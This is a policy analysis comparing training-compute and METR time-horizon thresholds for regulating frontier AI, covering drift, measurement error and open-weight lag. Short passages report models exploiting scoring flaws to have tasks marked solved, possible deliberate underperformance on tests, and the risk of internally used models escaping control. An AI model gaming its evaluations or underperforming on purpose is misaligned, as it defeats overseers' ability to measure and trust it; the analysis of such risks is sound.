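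These figures allow a rough estimate of over-inclusion if the line is meant to cover models near the frontier. In mid-2025, the two known models above 10^26 operations were both within a factor of ten of the largest run, so the line correctly covered both. In Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030, 235 models have crossed the line, but only about 11 released that year are within a factor of ten of the largest run. If those 11 make up the frontier, about 95% of the covered models fall outside it. Developers will have withdrawn some of the older models by then, which would reduce the number that still need oversight.

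If the target is a fixed level of danger, covering all 235 models could be correct. Later models trained with as much compute as Heron and better methods will usually be at least as capable. So if models of Heron's size were already dangerous in 2025, a developer who crosses the line in 2029 has probably built another dangerous model. Regulators would then have more work because there are more dangerous models to oversee.

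Some of the extra models will be harmless. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, whose compute went into producing realistic film. As computation gets cheaper, more companies can afford large runs for such purposes. A legislature concerned with danger therefore cannot judge from a rising count alone whether its line has come to cover models it shouldn't. It would also have to know what the newly covered models can do.

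### Lowering the line or raising it

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, by Winter and Bullock, is about legal rules whose proxies stop working as intended because legislators drafted the rules carelessly or technology changed in unforeseen ways. Heim and Koessler credit Winter and Bullock with identifying a dilemma that better training methods create for compute lines. As methods improve, a regulator has to lower the line to keep it at the same capability. But better methods also let less wealthy developers build capable models, and the regulator may want to raise the line to spare them.

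The $1 billion run can be used to estimate how quickly a falling line would reach small developers. If the American line had fallen threefold each year from 2023, after three years it would have been about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, and hardware would have become about 2.2 times cheaper per operation. A run at the line would then need about $18 million of hardware, which many start-ups and some universities could afford. Heim and Koessler expect that covering such developers would burden them heavily and be costly for regulators.

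Raising the line would avoid those costs, but Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator who raises it because hardware has become cheaper accepts a higher level of risk for society.

Heim and Koessler also give a safety reason for raising the line. Regulators set these lines as a precaution when they knew little about what large models could do. If tests show that models just above the line pose little risk, regulators could raise it to exempt those models while still covering dangerous ones. On this view, a precautionary line should tend to rise as regulators learn more, although better methods are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler therefore recommended in 2024 that the American government reconsider its line at least every couple of months, whereas California reviews its line once a year.

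### Revenue floors

A compute line used to spare small developers without any further rule. Heim and Koessler count this as an advantage of training compute, because compute rises with cost and only well-funded developers reach the line. The advantage shrinks as computation gets cheaper. The three state laws restore some of it by setting a $500 million revenue floor for their strictest duties.

The revenue floor leaves the definition of a frontier model unchanged. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that used investors' money to train a dangerous model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have only the lighter duties. A company with $600 million in revenue that trained a mediocre model with the same compute would have the full set. If a legislature is concerned with danger, the floor helps by sparing some developers of harmless models the full duties, but it also weakens the rules for some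 dangerous models. Heron-B stays outside the law however much its developer earns.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a different floor, $100 million in compute costs, and also covered distilled models. Legislators removed both provisions in March 2026, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. The cost floor would have drifted in the opposite direction from the compute line. Once computation became cheap enough, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost less than $100 million, and new models as capable as those covered before would have fallen outside the law. A fixed revenue floor can drift too, because more companies will pass $500 million as the industry grows.

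The errors of a fixed compute line, before any revenue floor, change as follows when methods improve and computation gets cheaper:

| Target | Under-inclusion | Over-inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed level of danger | Grows as developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute | Need not grow with the number of models; grows if more large runs produce harmless models or society becomes better protected |
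| Nearness to the frontier | Stays small while the largest runs keep growing; appears if a leading model uses less compute than the line | Grows as models far behind the leaders cross the line |

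## Whether a time-horizon line avoids missing efficient models

Suppose a law covered every AI system with a 50% time horizon above eight hours. Coverage would depend only on how well the finished system performs, so the operations that Heron-B's developer saved would make no difference. METR has published time horizons since March 2025, which give a fair idea of how such a line would work.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

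METR begins by timing people on tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the longest take a person about 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. They get the same instructions as the AI and work as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes a task in an hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary average is two and a half.

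Some tasks have no usable human completion times, often because too few people succeeded. METR uses an expert's estimate for these tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that they make up 29% of the tasks.

Next, METR connects the AI model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. The model attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. It relates the probability of success, p, to the time t that a person needs:

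ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log2(h / t)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length shrinks the odds of success by the same factor.

On the original suite, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the longer time and 4 to 1 at the shorter one, which is about 3.4 halvings away. The odds therefore shrink by about a third with each doubling (β ≈ 0.41), and the rest of the curve follows:

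| Time a skilled person needs | Estimated success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 min | 80% |
| 1 h 12 min | 69% |
| 2 h 24 min | 60% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% |
| 9 h 38 min | 40% |
| 19 h 16 min | 31% |

A legislature might prefer the 80% horizon because it reflects more dependable performance. But in a January 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, warned that the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent. The curve fitted to a model's results has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on very long tasks can flatten it and shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose a new version of Claude Opus 4.5 did better on long tasks, so that its 50% horizon rose to six hours and its odds of success fell by only 30% with each doubling of task length. Its 80% horizon would fall from 27 minutes to 24. If the law set its line at 25 minutes, this improvement would remove the model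 from the law's scope.

### Why training efficiency stops mattering

This calculation doesn't use training compute. If Heron and Heron-B succeed at the same tasks, they have the same time horizon, and an eight-hour line covers both or neither. A model with a given horizon would stay on the same side of the line whether the yearly efficiency factor g was 3 or 60.

A horizon line also captures capability that a count of training compute misses. A distilled model's horizon reflects whatever it learned from a larger model. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning all lengthen the horizon to the extent that they help a system finish tasks. METR estimates a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5 and four minutes for GPT-4, and a regulator could use these estimates to classify both models without knowing their training compute.

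Under a time-horizon line, two systems that perform equally get equal treatment, however their developers trained them. But this holds only if someone has tested them on tasks relevant to the danger, with a measurement precise enough to place them above or below the line.

### Whether software tasks are a guide to danger

METR's tasks are more relevant to some of the dangers named in SB 53 than to others. They include cybersecurity tasks, and they test software skills that a system would probably need to escape its developer's control, but they provide little direct evidence about biological weapons.

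This matters more because a system's horizon in one field is not a good guide to its horizon in another. In July 2025 METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing sets of tests. The best systems of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, science questions and mathematics contests. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required operating a computer through its screen.

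Time horizons grow at different rates in different fields. The horizon doubled about every 3 months for a mathematics contest and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software, rates that multiply it by 16 and 1.5 in a year. Legislators could raise or lower a software line to allow for a constant ratio between fields, but if a dangerous ability in biology improved faster than software skills, a fixed software line would miss more dangerous systems each year. METR cautioned that the data for single fields are noisy and suggested extending the method to ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, and CVE-Bench, a test about attacking known software flaws.

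ESM3, the protein-design model that falls below the European compute line, is an extreme case of a model that a time-horizon line would also miss. It was not built to write software, so METR's tasks could not measure its danger.

Task length may also be the wrong measure of difficulty for some kinds of harm. METR found that the length of a video hardly affected how well AI systems answered questions about it, and that the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether an AI could do it. It considers a time horizon meaningless when human time predicts success so weakly. Advice on a biological weapon might be such a case. A specialist could answer each question in five minutes, but only after years of training. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, a system that correctly answered a thousand of the weapon questions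 would show only that it can do five-minute tasks, even though it could be very dangerous.

The right success rate also depends on the harm. Someone who needs one working cyberattack can try again after a failure. The fitted curve puts Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on 19-hour tasks at about 31%. If the attempts were independent, five of them would produce at least one success 84% of the time, and the 50% horizon would greatly understate what a patient attacker could do.

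In METR's data, repetition helps much less than that. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have agreed about 60% of the time. A 50% horizon therefore mainly reflects which tasks a system can do at all, and retrying adds few new ones.

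### Real work and judgment

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and need no cooperation with other people. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that tasks so unlike real work reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or become dangerous. Companies have since published records of AI agents at work, which allow a more direct comparison.

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026 by the technology writer Ramez Naam, examined data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. AI agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons estimated from METR's benchmark were 41 times as long for Google, or about six hours, and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or about nine hours.

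The two sets of figures are not fully comparable. The benchmark horizons are extrapolated from the models' general test scores, because METR's older suite could not measure the latest systems properly. Naam also raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Part of the gap arises because METR's scale uses the times of contractors who are new to each problem, and Naam notes that a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. The same work can then count as ten hours on METR's scale and one hour on a company's. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a three- to fourfold gap.

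OpenAI's figures also show how much a time horizon depends on the success rate required. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a curve like METR's to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. That matches Naam's figure, though two points are few to base a curve on. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models.

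If systems do worse at real work than on METR's tasks, an eight-hour line covers some that cannot yet do eight hours of real work. If the danger depends on real work, the line then covers too many systems rather than too few. A fixed line does not drift just because the gap between benchmark and workplace performance widens among the leading systems. It drifts only if a new system with an eight-hour horizon is worse at real work than an older system with the same horizon. This could happen, because developers can train on almost any automatically marked task, and a system trained on many tasks like METR's may score above its general ability.

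The law would miss a dangerous system if its real ability exceeded its score. Judgment is one ability that automatic marking captures poorly. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of judgment alongside the usual software tasks. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

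The time horizon probably overstates how well current systems handle open-ended projects. A later model could become much better at choosing what to work on, and therefore more dangerous, while barely improving at well-defined tasks. If its time horizon stayed under eight hours, an eight-hour line would miss the change.

### How precisely METR can place a system

Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), gives an estimate of 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Both intervals include eight hours, so it is unclear from METR's data which side of the line either model is on.

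Legislators would have to decide how to handle this uncertainty. Neither model would be covered if the law required the whole interval to be above eight hours, but both would be if any part of it above eight hours were enough. The second rule would miss fewer dangerous systems but cover more harmless ones, especially when imprecise tests produced wide intervals.

The intervals are wide because METR has few long tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. METR also needs tasks that a system cannot do in order to put an upper limit on its ability. As Lee explains, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and failed too few for that limit to be firm.

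METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", and by May METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. This limit is less of a problem for a legal line than for a chart of progress. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month, it could establish only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. That would be enough to place the model above an eight-hour line, but a 40-hour line would have been unusable because it was beyond the range METR could measure reliably.

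Cheating is harder to deal with. A model sometimes exploits a flaw in the automated scoring to get a task marked as solved without doing the work. In June 2026 METR reported horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated such attempts. Counting them as failures gives a shorter horizon than counting them as successes. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

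All three figures are above eight hours, so an eight-hour line would cover the model whichever figure is used. Whether a 24-hour line would cover it depends on the rule about cheating. The longest figure is at least 24 times the shortest, which is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. A strict rule also shortens the horizon most for models that cheat often, even though readiness to break the rules of a task is a reason to watch a model more closely.

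The November update lets METR measure longer time horizons. It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended work. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. METR could probably apply a 40-hour line with the new tasks. At that rate, however, a suite with tasks ten times longer than the leading systems can handle would need replacing after about a year.

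### When the ruler changes

A FLOP is the same unit in 2026 as it was in 2023, but what an hour of time horizon means depends on the tasks, the people METR timed and how METR fits the curve. When any of these changes, a system can cross a threshold even if legislators haven't moved it.

METR (2026) replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 and retested 14 models. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 5 hours 21 minutes. If a law had drawn its line at five hours, Claude Opus 4.5 would have come under it without any change in what the model could do.

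Five weeks later, on 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps the fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 7% reduction would have been enough to put Claude Opus 4.5 back below five hours. METR's published estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14 and a half hours in February to 12 hours after the correction.

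METR regarded most of the January changes as normal, since the new figures generally lay within the old confidence intervals. The changes hardly matter for research on long-run trends, because horizons have grown from seconds to days, but they would matter a great deal to a developer close to a legal threshold.

Horizons also depend on which people are timed and how their times are averaged. METR estimates that different reasonable conventions could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Using the ordinary average of human times, for example, would lengthen them by about 25%. Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased group drawn from its own circle. If those people were slow, every task and every horizon would look longer than it is. A uniform error would matter little if legislators had set the line on the same scale. An error that affects only long tasks would be worse,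 and METR had measured human times for just 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem with METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 they dropped that assumption and estimated how difficulty rises with human time from the results of 26 AI systems. Their curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, on every score they used.

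Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the law set its line at ten minutes, a very small difference in ability could decide whether it covered a system. For six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates differed substantially from METR's, and some fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the two sets of estimates were nearly the same, so the choice between them would have little effect on an eight-hour line.

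In their re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost matched METR's horizons, so the re-analysis does not suggest that METR ranks systems badly. A line only divides systems into two groups, so it can work well even if the horizons' values in hours are misleading.

Because the scale is uneven, legislators who raise the line from 8 hours to 16 may exempt many systems or very few, depending on how much harder the longer tasks are. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the pattern found so far to continue in tasks longer than those METR had tested, and another flat stretch could occur at any greater length.

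*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles and concluded that the resulting horizons depended on the human times, the type of problem and the mix of attempts available for each model. A statute that said only "eight hours" would leave all of this to whoever ran the test, which is a further reason to write the tasks into the law.

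A legislature could instead fix the suite and the method of calculation by law. That would keep the scale constant, but developers would train on the tasks, and the suite would run out of tasks hard enough to measure new models, as the last one did. The legislature could also define the line by a reference model, so that the law covers every system that does at least as well as, say, Claude Opus 4.5 on the current suite. When testers changed the suite, they would retest the reference model and adjust the number of hours, so they would need lasting access to it. METR could not repeat its tests for some of the 33 models in its original series because they were no longer publicly available.

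### Which systems someone measures, and when

METR tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, including time to fix broken tasks and check for cheating.

The gaps are larger among less advanced models. METR left some models out of its January re-test because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to affect the trend. This is a sensible way to save effort when charting progress, but in a law concerned with danger it would exclude the systems that a horizon line is supposed to catch. Heron-B appears in 2028 behind thirty better models, so a tester interested in the frontier would have little reason to test it.

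A law would therefore have to require developers to test their own systems or pay someone else to do so. At present, companies like to report long horizons. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting to outdo each other's scores. But a developer whose model was close to a legal threshold would benefit from reporting a shorter horizon. Deliberate underperformance, whether arranged by the developer or unprompted by anyone, could also hide a model's real ability, which is why METR examined GPT-5's reasoning for signs of it.

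Even an honest test measures a system in only one configuration. METR chooses a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, then runs the full suite with limits on time and on how much text the model can produce. If another developer later builds a better scaffold or lets the model reason for longer, the horizon rises without further training. Suppose a model scores six hours at release, and a year later better tools would raise its score to nine. The eight-hour line should now cover it, but the official result remains six until someone tests it again.

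The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may not know about the improved version. A compute line also misses improvements from better tools. With a horizon line, somebody can at least correct the result by repeating the test.

The clearest advantage of compute is that a developer can know the figure before training and start preparing safety measures at once. A developer could try to predict a model's time horizon from earlier models or from scores on other tests, but even direct measurements have typically been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and a prediction would add its own error. A time-horizon line would therefore do badly on California's criterion that developers can tell in advance whether the law applies.

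The delay matters most for models that companies use internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which ended with a report on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and its staff were already using unreleased models to speed up their research. METR's public list covers only public models. If a law's duties began when a model's time horizon was published, they would begin after the company had already used such a model internally for weeks or months. The model could escape control there without being released.

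A law could reduce the delay by requiring tests of partly trained versions and a full test before staff use a model. If the leading horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by only about 10% during a two-week evaluation but more than triples during a six-month wait for public release.

### The gaps that close and the gaps that remain

If a law targets a fixed level of danger, a time-horizon line removes the error that grows fastest under a compute line. A general-purpose model no longer falls outside the law just because its developer used better methods, trained it on a larger model's output, or moved compute from training to reasoning. Legislators don't have to know the value of g or lower the line as methods improve.

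Better methods can still cause a time-horizon line to miss models, because they increase the number of developers whose systems need testing. Epoch AI's 2025 count lists 324 models above 10^23 operations, and one team testing them one after another, at one to two weeks each, would need between six and twelve years. Simpler tests could quickly rule out most of them, but dangerous systems will go unnoticed if the number of capable developers grows faster than the capacity to test their systems. However many teams there are, the line will also miss specialised models such as ESM3 unless legislators add tasks from their fields.

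A law aimed at the frontier requires far fewer tests, because only a handful of companies build the leading models. METR already gives those models priority. Once the best systems have passed the eight-hour line, a new general-purpose leader will almost certainly be above it too, even if it took less than 10^26 operations to train. The law would mainly miss leading models during the months between the end of training and the first reliable test.

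## How ordinary commercial systems come to cross a fixed capability line

A time-horizon line covers efficient models that a compute line would miss. But ordinary commercial products soon match the best system of a given year, so a fixed time-horizon line comes to cover them too. METR's estimates go back far enough to show how quickly this would have happened with a line set in early 2025.

### A one-hour line drawn in February 2025

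When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, no earlier model that METR had tested had a longer time horizon. On Time Horizon 1.1, the suite that METR introduced a year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet measures 60 minutes. A line at one hour would have covered that model and no other. METR has since measured 18 more above it:

| Released | Time Horizon 1.1 | Original suite |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (2 h 1 min) | o4-mini (1 h 19 min) |
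| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (1 h 41 min) | Claude Sonnet 4 (1 h 15 min) |
| July 2025 | | Grok 4 (1 h 49 min) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (3 h 34 min) | Claude Opus 4.1 (1 h 54 min) |
| September 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2 h 2 min) |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (5 h 20 min), Gemini 3 Pro (3 h 57 min), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (3 h 57 min) | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (6 h 34 min) | |
| February–March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (11 h 59 min), GPT-5.3-Codex (6 h 30 min), Gemini 3.1 Pro (5 h 50 min), GPT-5.4 (5 h 42 min) | |
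| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version (at least 16 h) | |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (11 h 18 min, counting cheating as failure) | |

Cheaper models soon crossed the line. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small, low-priced reasoning model, did so after two months. OpenAI charged $4.40 per million tokens of its output (a token is a word or part of one), while Anthropic charged $15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Claude Sonnet 4, the middle model in Anthropic's range, crossed in May.

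The measurements are less decisive than they appear in the table. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 38 minutes to 2 hours 12 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4, and starts at 59 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A law that required the whole interval to be above one hour would have excluded both models, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would still have covered GPT-5 in August 2025, because that model's interval starts just below two hours. The stricter rule would therefore have delayed the crossing by some months.

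GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been over the line on any of METR's figures. When the model was released, METR estimated its time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. In the same evaluation, METR described the model as a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 in terms of the danger that it could automate AI research or copy itself beyond its developer's control. Whether a law should cover such a model anyway depends on what the law is meant to do.

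None of the open-weight models in METR's data reached an hour. On the original suite, METR measured DeepSeek-R1-0528 at 32 minutes, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 45 minutes and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 58 minutes. Kimi K2 Thinking fell two minutes short of the one-hour line, but it would have crossed in November 2025 if the legislature had defined the line as "at least as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet", which scored 56 minutes on the same suite.

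METR's log of additions to its data, which runs to May 2026, lists no open-weight models after Kimi K2 Thinking. Later open-weight models have almost certainly passed a one-hour horizon. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The leading closed models of early 2026 had horizons of more than five hours. The institute's comparison concerned cybersecurity, so it does not give a horizon for either model, but both would have to be far worse at other software tasks than at cybersecurity to fall below one hour.

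Customers use these models for paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025. But they consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue.

The evidence on small models is more mixed. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, which gives much shorter horizons than METR's method. Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 reached 1.05 minutes, close to the 1.10 minutes of the best open-weight model tested and level with models more than 30 times its size. *AgentFloor* (2026) compares small open-weight models with GPT-5 at using software tools. A 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 did better than GPT-5 on the simplest tasks and came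 within nine percentage points on harder ones. It did worse at planning under constraints that lasted through 8 to 12 steps. A horizon line measures performance on long tasks, so small models may cross it later than their other scores suggest. But GPT-5 passed only 10% of those planning tasks, so the test is weak evidence of how far apart the two models are.

### What raising the line achieves

A legislature could try to keep ordinary products out by starting with a higher line. Suppose the leading horizon is h0 today and doubles every D months. It reaches a line at H after

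T(H) = D × log2(H / h0)

months. If followers match the leaders L months later, they cross the same line at T(H) + L. The line separates leaders from followers only between those two dates, a period of L months. H does not affect its length.

With a four-month doubling time and a six-month lag, leaders cross a one-hour line in February 2025 and followers cross it in August 2025. If the legislature chooses eight hours instead, the leaders cross in February 2026 and the followers in August 2026. In both cases, the law covers only the leaders for six months and then covers both groups.

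Raising the line postpones the first crossing. If the line is multiplied by k, the time horizon must double log2(k) more times to reach it, so the delay is D × log2(k), where D is the doubling time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, compares METR's trend with a human workday, workweek, workmonth and workyear. The next table gives the delay from raising a one-hour line to each of these, at three doubling times. Seven months is METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025, four months is Newsroom America's figure for the same plot, and 89 days is METR's estimate for the period since 2024 on Time Horizon 1.1.

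| New line | Doublings | Delay at 7 months | Delay at 4 months | Delay at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday (8 hours) | 3.0 | 21 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Workweek (40 hours) | 5.3 | 37 months | 21 months | 16 months |
| Workmonth (167 hours) | 7.4 | 52 months | 30 months | 22 months |
| Workyear (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | 77 months | 44 months | 32 months |

The top row can be checked against METR's data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a one-hour time horizon in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 became the first model above eight hours 12 months later, in February 2026, as a four-month doubling time implies. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to reach 16 hours, about 14 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one. A legislator relying on the seven-month trend would have expected that to take 28 months.

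Even specialists underestimated the pace. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR had published an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR has very few tasks that long.

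The formula also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If task difficulty has another flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, raising the line across it would delay the crossing by much less time than the table gives.

### How far behind the followers are

METR has measured enough open-weight models on its original suite to test the assumption of a constant lag. For each one, the table shows the first closed model whose measured horizon was at least as long, to the nearest minute.

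| Open-weight model | Horizon | Earlier closed model | Horizon | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 5 min | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 min | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 18 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 19 min | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | 32 min | o1 (December 2024) | 41 min | 5 months |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 45 min | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 min | 6 months |
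| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 58 min | o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | 94 and 79 min | 7 months |

From the end of 2024, the lag stayed between five and seven months while the open-weight horizon more than tripled. A line at 18 minutes would have separated the two groups for about as long as a line at 58 minutes, as the formula predicts. The table has only five rows, and each horizon could be wrong by a factor of two, but Epoch AI's general capability scale independently supports the last row. Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145.05 on that scale and o4-mini scores 144.92, which also implies a lag of seven months.

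Most estimates from 2026 are shorter. The AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its figure from a Mozilla report, and Epoch AI's estimate in May 2026 was also four months. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match a closed American model. It still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

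The newsletter writer thezvi is more sceptical in *On Kimi K3*, putting that model at least four months behind, and six at a best guess. Thezvi thinks Kimi K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practice, partly because Moonshot trained it on the output of Anthropic's models and reported every score at maximum effort. A capability line based on benchmark tasks would still cover the model once its score crossed the line, however well it worked in practice.

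These lags are measured in months, and models now improve more in a month than they used to. If horizons double every seven months, a follower six months behind has a horizon a little over half as long as the leader's. If they double every four months, the follower's horizon is only about a third as long. The gap in capability can therefore widen even if followers cross each line as soon after the leaders as they did before.

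The lag could grow again if leading companies stopped outsiders from learning from their models' outputs. A fixed line would then distinguish leaders from followers for longer, but only until the followers reached it.

### Prices per token and per finished task

Price partly determines how ordinary a covered system is. Developers of open-weight models usually charge far less per token than the leading American companies, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the models without paying the developer. People disagree about how much customers save per completed task.

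*AgentFloor* finds open-weight models cheaper per passed task at every level of reliability it examined. A forum user, louismegatron, similarly calculated from METR's original data that two attempts by a Chinese open-weight model roughly matched one by the leading model of the day and still cost less. The calculation overstates the benefit of the second attempt because it treats the two as independent, whereas retrying adds few new successes in METR's data.

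The cheaper models also tend to use more tokens. Kimi K2 Thinking used many more than most of its competitors for comparable results, and thezvi describes Kimi K3 as slow and heavy in its token use. Suppose an open-weight model costs a fifth as much per token as a closed one, uses three times as many tokens per attempt, and passes 40% of tasks where the closed model passes 60%. It then costs 60% as much as the closed model per attempt, but 90% as much per passed task.

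The heaviest users are spending more even as prices fall. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay, up 62% in a month. The figure for researchers at the 90th percentile had doubled to $23,000.

A horizon line does not depend on token use or running cost. A model that needs three times as many tokens to finish an eight-hour task still has an eight-hour horizon, and so does one that costs a tenth as much to run. Lower prices bring more customers to covered systems and let more companies build products on them.

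### Longer unsupervised work as a product

Customers pay for what a model can do, not for the compute used to train it. A developer who finds a way to train the same model with half the operations can stay below a compute line without users noticing. To stay below a horizon line, though, the developer has to sell a system that finishes shorter tasks.

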